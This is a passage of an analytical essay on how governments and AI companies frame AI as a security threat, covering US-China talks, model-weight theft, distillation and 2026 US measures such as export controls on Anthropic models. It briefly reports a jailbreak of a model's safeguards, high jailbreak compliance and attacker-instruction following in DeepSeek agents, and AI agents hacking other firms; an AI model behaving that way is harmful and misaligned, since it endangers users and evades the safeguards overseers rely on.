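In each case he found two competing stories, one in which the danger threatened humanity and required mutual restraint, and another in which a rival threatened the nation and required strength. He concluded that attempts to protect humanity failed when the great powers did not reach a consensus on the first story, usually because the second had prevailed. Such attempts were more successful, at least for a time, with the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

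The clearest failure is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a very clear example of macrosecuritization. His plan would have created an international authority over atomic energy, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

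Futerman applied this to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" in the summer of 2024. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". He found that only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three were about an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner had written that the scenario that worried him most was an adversary stealing the key model weights just before superintelligence. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the same story that had led to failure in Sears's cases, and that his prediction of a government project might help to bring one about.

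Word counts are only weak evidence of what a writer thinks, and Aschenbrenner would say that an American victory would protect everyone. He may also have named China because he believed it was the larger danger. But Futerman's point about prediction is serious, because an essay that persuades officials that a race is inevitable gives them a reason to start one.

### A definition that assumes the result

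Readers of Futerman's argument objected to how Sears defined failure. For Sears, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of a danger to humanity and states do not do enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger". Failure therefore leaves humanity in danger simply by definition. Futerman had written that national securitization was "definitionally" dangerous if it led to failure. He later admitted that he had put this badly, and that he could imagine states acting effectively without ever treating the danger as a threat to humanity.

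This objection doesn't affect the empirical part of the claim, that the national story causes states to do too little, and Sears's cases are relevant to it. But it is difficult to show cause and effect with ten cases. By 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union already distrusted each other, and distrust alone could have produced both the national story and the failure of the Baruch plan. In that case, asking Aschenbrenner to write about humanity instead of China would change little.

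Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which studies the same atomic negotiations and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, so that an emergency comes to seem like a permanent condition. They count no successful macrosecuritization of nuclear weapons, though Sears saw at least partial success on proliferation and nuclear winter. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, suggests that nuclear deterrence gives states a stable sense of who they are in the world, so they find it hard to give up even when they recognise the danger.

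If Sears is right, the story that governments and experts tell about AI over the next few years matters a lot. If the fault lies with the system of sovereign states, even a very good story might lead to speeches but no action.

Efforts to protect humanity may not need a security framing. Vuori found that campaigners for a ban on nuclear weapons made more progress by talking about the suffering of victims than about the end of civilisation. Their campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Similarly, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the safety reports Biden required from AI developers resemble what governments already demand from drug companies and aircraft makers. They think securitization would be necessary for a government or international agency to register and control every AI system above a certain capability, but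 not for more modest rules.

### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also give a reason to doubt that framing AI as a threat to the nation must conflict with framing it as a threat to humanity. Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon against its own people. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. These measures would make people everywhere safer, even if the government's motive were purely national.

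The same can be true even when the motive is rivalry. If the United States forces its AI companies to protect their weights from Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to get. In their historical example, states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and only then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the world became safer from biological attack. They also argue that getting one government to act is easier than starting with a treaty.

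The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspection system that could have detected this. American restraint reduced the danger, but it did not produce restraint in the Soviet Union, where it was most needed.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that national securitization can also make things worse, through military competition, careless racing or a strike on a rival's data centres. They conclude that the measures matter more than the referent object. This seems right, and it is better than simply treating universal language as good and national language as bad. Officials who fear what AI can do tend to choose measures that also help other countries, while those who fear that a rival will get it first tend to choose measures that other countries will want to match.

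### Chinese models and the 2026 dialogue

CAISI's tests of Chinese models reflect both fear for the nation and fear for humanity. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An AI agent running on it was also about 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. These weaknesses endanger the model's users and the people around them. CAISI published the findings, so a hospital in Brazil can act on them and DeepSeek's engineers can use them to improve the model. The testers needed no agreement with China because DeepSeek had published the weights.

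The evaluators nevertheless sorted models by nationality, which is a poor way to find dangers that do not come from a rival. The AI agents reported in 2026 to have hacked into other companies belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. CAISI has tested American models too, under voluntary agreements, but officials can more easily publicise a failure in an adversary's model than in one their government is trying to sell abroad.

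The US-China talks of September 2026 are a harder test for Sears, because the US government had described AI mainly as a contest. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese officials instead called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. Days after the summit, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and in October he announced a task force on the technology under his intelligence chief.

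These events don't fit a strong version of Sears's thesis, in which national framing prevents cooperation altogether, but they do fit a weaker one, in which it only limits cooperation. Neither government is known to have accepted any limit on its own AI development. Two states could set up a channel for warning each other about accidents without agreeing that humanity is in danger, and it would be useful to them even if each meant to win.

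China's position is also ambiguous. Xi has said, "No global problem can be solved by any one country alone", and Chinese diplomats often speak of a shared future for humankind. Vuori argues that such language helps China present itself consistently as its position among the major powers changes. He adds that a state that speaks for humanity is usually also seeking leadership. Chinese officials may well mean what they say about AI, but this language alone is no better evidence of restraint than Baruch's was in 1946.

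The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Both governments continued to treat each other as the main threat. The Soviet arsenal grew several times over between 1963 and 1972, when the two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear arms.

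## AI companies, stolen models and the language of security

In April 2018, OpenAI described AI both as a danger to humanity and as a field in which America should lead. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and worried that the last stages of AI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. The same month, Jack Clark of OpenAI testified to a House subcommittee and attached the charter to his testimony. Clark (2018) recommended policies that would let the United States lead in AI, and thought that leading would let the country coordinate the world's response.

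The companies were therefore already using the national argument before 2025 and did not take it from Washington that year, but from then on they relied on it more and used it to support different requests.

### What the companies wanted, before and after 2024

OpenAI's position changed most on regulation. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it favoured independent audits before developers released new systems, wanted major governments to have insight into the largest training runs, and thought the most advanced developers might one day have to limit the growth of their computing power. By March 2025, when it sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI Action Plan, OpenAI was warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it wanted to work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis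 and objected to "overly burdensome state laws". Fortune (2025) noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had "begged for AI regulation many times over the years".

OpenAI also moved away from its founding language. In tax filings for 2016 and 2017, it said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In Fortune (2026), the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim complains that neither the OpenAI foundation nor the company now explicitly mentions safety in its mission. According to the news site index.vn (2026), OpenAI reversed its charter's position on competing with other developers in the principles it published in April 2026.

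Google used similar language in March 2025, describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission on the plan.

The companies agreed more on China as a rival than on how the government should respond. Meyer (2025) compared the submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and found that their requests differed. Meta had not published its proposals. Anthropic asked for more government testing of models, tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued in February that President Biden's limits on chip exports would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Both companies appealed to America's lead over China, Anthropic to support tighter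 export controls and Microsoft to support looser ones.

Most of the companies also relaxed their rules on military use:

- January 2024: OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses, though customers still could not use its models to develop weapons.
- June 2024: Anthropic announced exceptions that let government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence.
- November 2024: Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, although its licence had ruled out military use.
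- February 2025: Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Microsoft had no such ban to drop. Smith had promised in 2018 to keep supplying the American armed forces, despite objections from some employees. Three of the four changes came before Trump returned to office, so his policies cannot explain them.

### What the text analyses can show

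Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so counts are a useful check. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words under 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. They then used software to find clusters of phrases and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

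| Uses on OpenAI's website | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and variants | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| "Risk" | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| "Ethics" | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

At the rate of those seven months, "safe" would have appeared about 550 times in 2025, fewer than in 2024 but many more than in 2023. So OpenAI did not stop talking about safety when it began to ask for lighter regulation. However, the counts do not include "security", so they cannot show whether its use grew faster. They are also raw totals, so some of the rise may mean only that OpenAI published more. Counts also combine different meanings of a word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule by which a learning system chooses its actions.

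Wilfley and colleagues, whose main subject was ethics, concluded that OpenAI had absorbed it into safety and alignment, at the expense of questions about justice and society. If they are right, bias and fairness were already getting less attention under the word "safety", well before anyone replaced it with "security".

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical discourse analysis of AI executives, describes the period after ChatGPT's launch as a shift "from safety to action". This is consistent with the counts, because a company can publish more pages about safety tests while its executives talk to politicians about opportunity. Léonard and Kaunert's point about multiple audiences applies to companies as well as governments.

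Company safety frameworks are better evidence of which risks the companies plan for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies concentrated on categories they had defined in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had almost no process for finding unknown risks. On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice. Still, companies had planned most thoroughly for the risks that fit a security frame, which are also the easiest to test.

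Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic's policy moved in this direction in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would now pause development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Why weight theft fits a security frame

Of all the dangers that AI companies describe, the theft of model weights fits a security frame best. The thief has a purpose, the owner cannot make the weights secret again, and the remedy resembles the way governments already protect military secrets. These are close to the conditions that Buzan and Wæver thought would help a security claim succeed. But theft threatens a country's survival only if the stolen model can do enormous harm.

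RAND researchers (2024) set out how much protection model weights would need against different attackers. They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker, with each level including the protections of those below it.

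| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software |
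| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3 would stop anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a determined great power, so the upper levels are informed guesses. The researchers thought SL5 was not possible in 2024 and that some of the measures it requires might take about five years to develop.

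High security levels also slow down research. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4, though she said nobody had stated this publicly. Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, but the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic warned Washington about Chinese espionage, but it was thus not claiming that it could stop a determined Chinese operation.

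Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used this weakness to argue for publishing weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), he wrote that foreign spies could steal models fairly easily, so closing models would mainly deprive smaller companies and universities of them. Publishing weights suited Meta's business because it did not make money by selling access to models, as secrecy suited OpenAI's.

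### Known cases of theft

No one has shown that foreign spies were involved in the best-known leaks of model weights. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in March 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral, a French company, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. RAND's researchers count these as one known case, "and arguably two", in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time.

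In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese companies, of economic espionage. He had taken files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, which are used to build models, but not the weights of a model.

The danger could be large even though few cases are public. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason for caution, but it also means outsiders cannot check claims by officials or executives that the problem is getting worse.

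### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The practice is legal and common, and AI companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who covertly collect answers from a competitor's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" by Chinese companies, according to Financial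 Express' *What is AI distillation*. China called the claims unfounded.

Distillation differs from weight theft because the original weights stay on the company's servers, so securing those servers does not prevent it. The defence is to detect fraudulent accounts, but this has limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have also bought records of conversations from people with legitimate accounts.

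Anthropic called the copying a national security risk. It argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread, and that foreign developers could supply these models to armies, intelligence agencies and surveillance systems.

CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak fits the claim about weak safeguards, but it does not show that copying was the cause, since a developer can neglect safeguards without copying another model. It is also unclear how much dangerous knowledge copying transfers, because if the original model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the copy is trained on the refusal. General skills such as programming, which are useful for cyberattacks, probably transfer better.

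Foreign armies can use any capable model whose weights are public. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama.

It is unknown how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured it. The number of fraudulent accounts is evidence of cheating, but it does not show how far behind the firms would have been without it.

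In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who used to run the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He clearly has a side in the dispute, but so does Anthropic, which loses customers if a rival sells similar answers for less.

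### Do the companies mean it?

Security language can help AI companies win government contracts, such as those worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It can also support a case for lighter regulation, as in OpenAI's March 2025 submission, and persuade the government to restrict foreign competitors. Such restrictions are worth more than a contract if the competitors are cheaper.

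Abiri gives the fullest version of the argument about regulation. He accepts that AI creates real national security problems, but thinks they call for more regulation. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this would make sense only if a lead lasted, if rules seriously slowed companies down, and if getting ahead without safeguards made a country safer. As evidence that a lead would not last, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

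He concludes that the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. That is plausible, but he is inferring their motives. If copying helped to close the gap, a lasting lead may also be more achievable than he suggests, since better protection might keep the gap open for longer.

The companies can reply that the threats are real and protection is expensive. RAND's researchers list breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. But spending on security is by itself weak evidence that a company believes its own warnings about states, because any company would protect an asset that cost as much as Google's Gemini Ultra, reportedly almost $200 million to train. Fear of ordinary industrial spies is enough to justify SL3. A company that accepted the delays of SL4 or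 SL5 would be giving better evidence.

Other evidence would also help to distinguish a sincere warning from a convenient one:

- whether the company supports rules that bind itself as well as its rivals;
- whether it discloses its own breaches as readily as it accuses others;
- whether it lets outsiders check its security;
- whether it keeps its position when doing so costs money.

OpenAI did poorly on disclosure in 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where its staff discussed their work. The New York Times reported more than a year later that executives had told employees but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but outsiders could not judge this for themselves.

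In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The decision is hard to explain as a sales tactic, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is right about China.

### Limits on the government and calls to slow down

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 shows that AI companies did not simply follow the government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

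Amodei accepted the threat and the need for military AI but refused two exceptional measures, arguing that they would damage what he wanted to defend. In the same statement, he affirmed "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and other democracies. Wæver's theory tends to obscure the option of accepting a security claim while refusing some measures, because it treats such a claim as a claim to use whatever means are necessary.

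Seven months later Amodei was warning of danger to everyone. On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents built by American companies had hacked into other firms, he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, Altman agreed and promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Later that month Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on the risks.

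Some employees went further. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares in the company vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Judged by what it cost him, his warning is among the more credible ones. The cost shows that he was sincere, but not how large the danger is.

In these appeals, AI itself was the threat and humanity was what needed protection, so they are closer to macrosecuritization than to OpenAI's 2025 submission. Not every company joined in. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

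Commercial motives are possible here too, because leading companies could gain if everyone slows down together. Anthropic and OpenAI made firm promises only about evaluators, and neither committed to a particular pace. Reuters reported that OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation that month. This was a real change from the voluntary partnership it had wanted in 2025, although a single national law might also suit it better than fifty state laws.

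Amodei's two positions are compatible if a lead over China gives American companies time to slow down. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024, and Futerman's objection that it is politically hard to use such a lead to slow down applies to both arguments.

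## What governments have done in the name of AI security

For most of 2025 the American and British governments talked about AI security without taking new powers over the companies that build AI. The United States went further in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most capable models for government review. Ten days later his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using.

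### Which measures are exceptional

Officials can bypass normal political rules by setting aside a procedure that would usually apply, removing a decision from public or legal scrutiny, or compelling somebody to act. Compulsion alone is the weakest evidence of this, since governments compel people to pay taxes and drug companies to run trials. It is stronger evidence when officials use a power that legislators designed for something else, or refuse to explain themselves.

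| Measure | Bypasses normal rules? | Reduces scrutiny? | Compels anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic, early 2026 | Disputed in court | Partly | Yes, military contractors |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | Partly, through classified tests | No |
| Halt to CAISI's published evaluations, June 2026 | No | Yes | Only the center's staff |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
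| Super Intelligence Force and White House Accord, autumn 2026 | No | Possibly | No |
| American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026 | No | Partly | Yes, if it becomes law |
| British AI Taskforce and Cabinet committee, autumn 2026 | No | No | No |

### How Executive Order 14409 came about

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave the model only to selected partners so they could repair important software first. The US administration, which had spent a year removing rules on AI, now had to consider writing new ones.

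*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) discusses a New York Times report of 4 May that officials were considering having the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence review new models. Hatheway objects that a review with no consequences is not oversight, and that a scheme designed with the companies would lack independence.

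Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* likewise attributes the withdrawal to fears for American competitiveness. The abandoned draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days and adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

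Officials had a specific danger in mind. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes models that can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists three aims together: better cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, and keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation".

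### How the voluntary review works

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in four steps:

1. The NSA's director uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as one.
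3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, so the public could get it later, or never. Some reports wrongly described the period as a wait before public release.

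In section 3(c), Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. They could still use other laws, and the Commerce Department soon did.

The rest of the order is ordinary administration. Trump told agencies to improve their own cyber defences, hire specialists and use existing criminal laws to prosecute people who break into computers with AI. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials could find and fix software flaws together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not requested money specifically for the clearinghouse.

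Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, Trump's compels no developer to report anything, but it involves more secrecy. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but notes that officials would set up extensive procedures, including the classified tests. CAISI had already been testing unreleased models for some time, although the firm describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The order was new in having security agencies decide which models mattered.

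There are good reasons to classify the tests, since publishing them would help attackers and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. These reasons apply much less to the framework that sets the terms on which companies take part. Officials had until 1 August to write it, and CBS News reported in September that they had finished it in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the definition of a covered model was so narrow that it missed important ones, one of the gaps the Congressional Research Service had warned about in July. The Service was also concerned that major developers might decline to join.

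On 5 June Trump signed a related memorandum, NSPM-11, on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He wanted them to have broad access to the most advanced models, and wanted those models to be reliable and controllable. In the order, "security" mainly means protecting computers and the public from AI-assisted attacks, but in the memorandum it also covers defence use.

### CAISI stops publishing

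The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role, while the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency write the framework. Some officials complained that Trump had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

The complaint comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June report in Hindustan Times that relies on people familiar with the matter. They said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The White House had also made CAISI remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to test models internally.

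Five months later it still had not resumed. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its director had lost his job within days of taking it in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

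The first director was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought he was dismissed because of the administration's feud with the company. If they were right, the White House was already choosing testers based on their connections before it tightened its control over the testers.

Some people expect the new arrangement to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which is possible, since $10 million a year does not buy much influence. But a tester who answers to the White House has a reason to soften results that would embarrass a president who wants American AI to win. An informal reporting line makes this worse because outsiders cannot see which instructions the staff receive. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions about model safety should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

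No law required CAISI to publish its evaluations, so officials broke no rule by stopping publication. But the halt reduced scrutiny more than anything in the order did. Security work does not require this kind of silence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute works with the intelligence agencies and still publishes research, though it keeps some findings private.

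### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. Anyone who gets past those safeguards has something close to Mythos 5.

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend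 access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN article, says the report came from Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up only minor, already known weaknesses, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

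Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem small, and the government did not publish its evidence. Outsiders could not tell who was right. CAISI might have told them, but it had just stopped publishing.

The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours and a public explanation would have drawn attention to the danger. But the need for speed does not explain why the directive targeted foreign nationals. Taken literally, it barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using the model but not an American fraudster. Officials used a law about foreigners because that was the law they had, so the measure matched their legal power more closely than it matched the danger.

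There may have been a second reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export controls suit that problem much better.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American institutions on an approved list, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on how it would release "Mythos, Fable and future models". For Anthropic, at least, the voluntary review had become something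 it accepted to get its products back.

That same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Nobody ordered OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Semafor saw the beginnings of a "new regulatory regime" in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

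This was the clearest exceptional measure of the period. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, officials gave no reasons for it, and it conflicted with a review scheme that the president had declared voluntary ten days before. An appeal would also have been hard, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control statute from ordinary court review. Yet Lutnick made almost no claim of a threat and gave no speech about national survival. A search for alarming speeches alone would therefore miss this case, though it would find Peter Kyle's speech in Munich, which claimed a threat but came with no exceptional measure.

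### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The administration had already used the language of security against Anthropic that winter. When Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law behind that label is meant to protect military systems from suppliers an adversary might use for sabotage. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

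The company was given the label for refusing contract terms, and nobody had shown that a foreign state was working through it. The Pentagon could have bought its AI from another supplier, as it soon did from OpenAI. The label seems to have added only a penalty that would reach other contractors. A defender of the label would argue that an army cannot depend on software whose maker may object to a mission halfway through. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but the Pentagon could do so without the label.

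Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different statute.

Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, connects this dispute with the export controls, and notes that Anthropic still did not know the reason for the controls when they ended. The dispute and the controls were more than three months apart, and Amazon's warning is a simpler explanation for the controls. Still, a government that has recently used a security law to punish a company will find it harder to persuade people that its next security measure against that company is about security.

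### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Trump responded with a voluntary pact, the White House Accord. He signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and praised "tremendous self-policing". No one can enforce the accord in court, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

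Days later he created a body to oversee the subject. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the first members of the Super Intelligence Force, whose name follows the president's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence":

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition;
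- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

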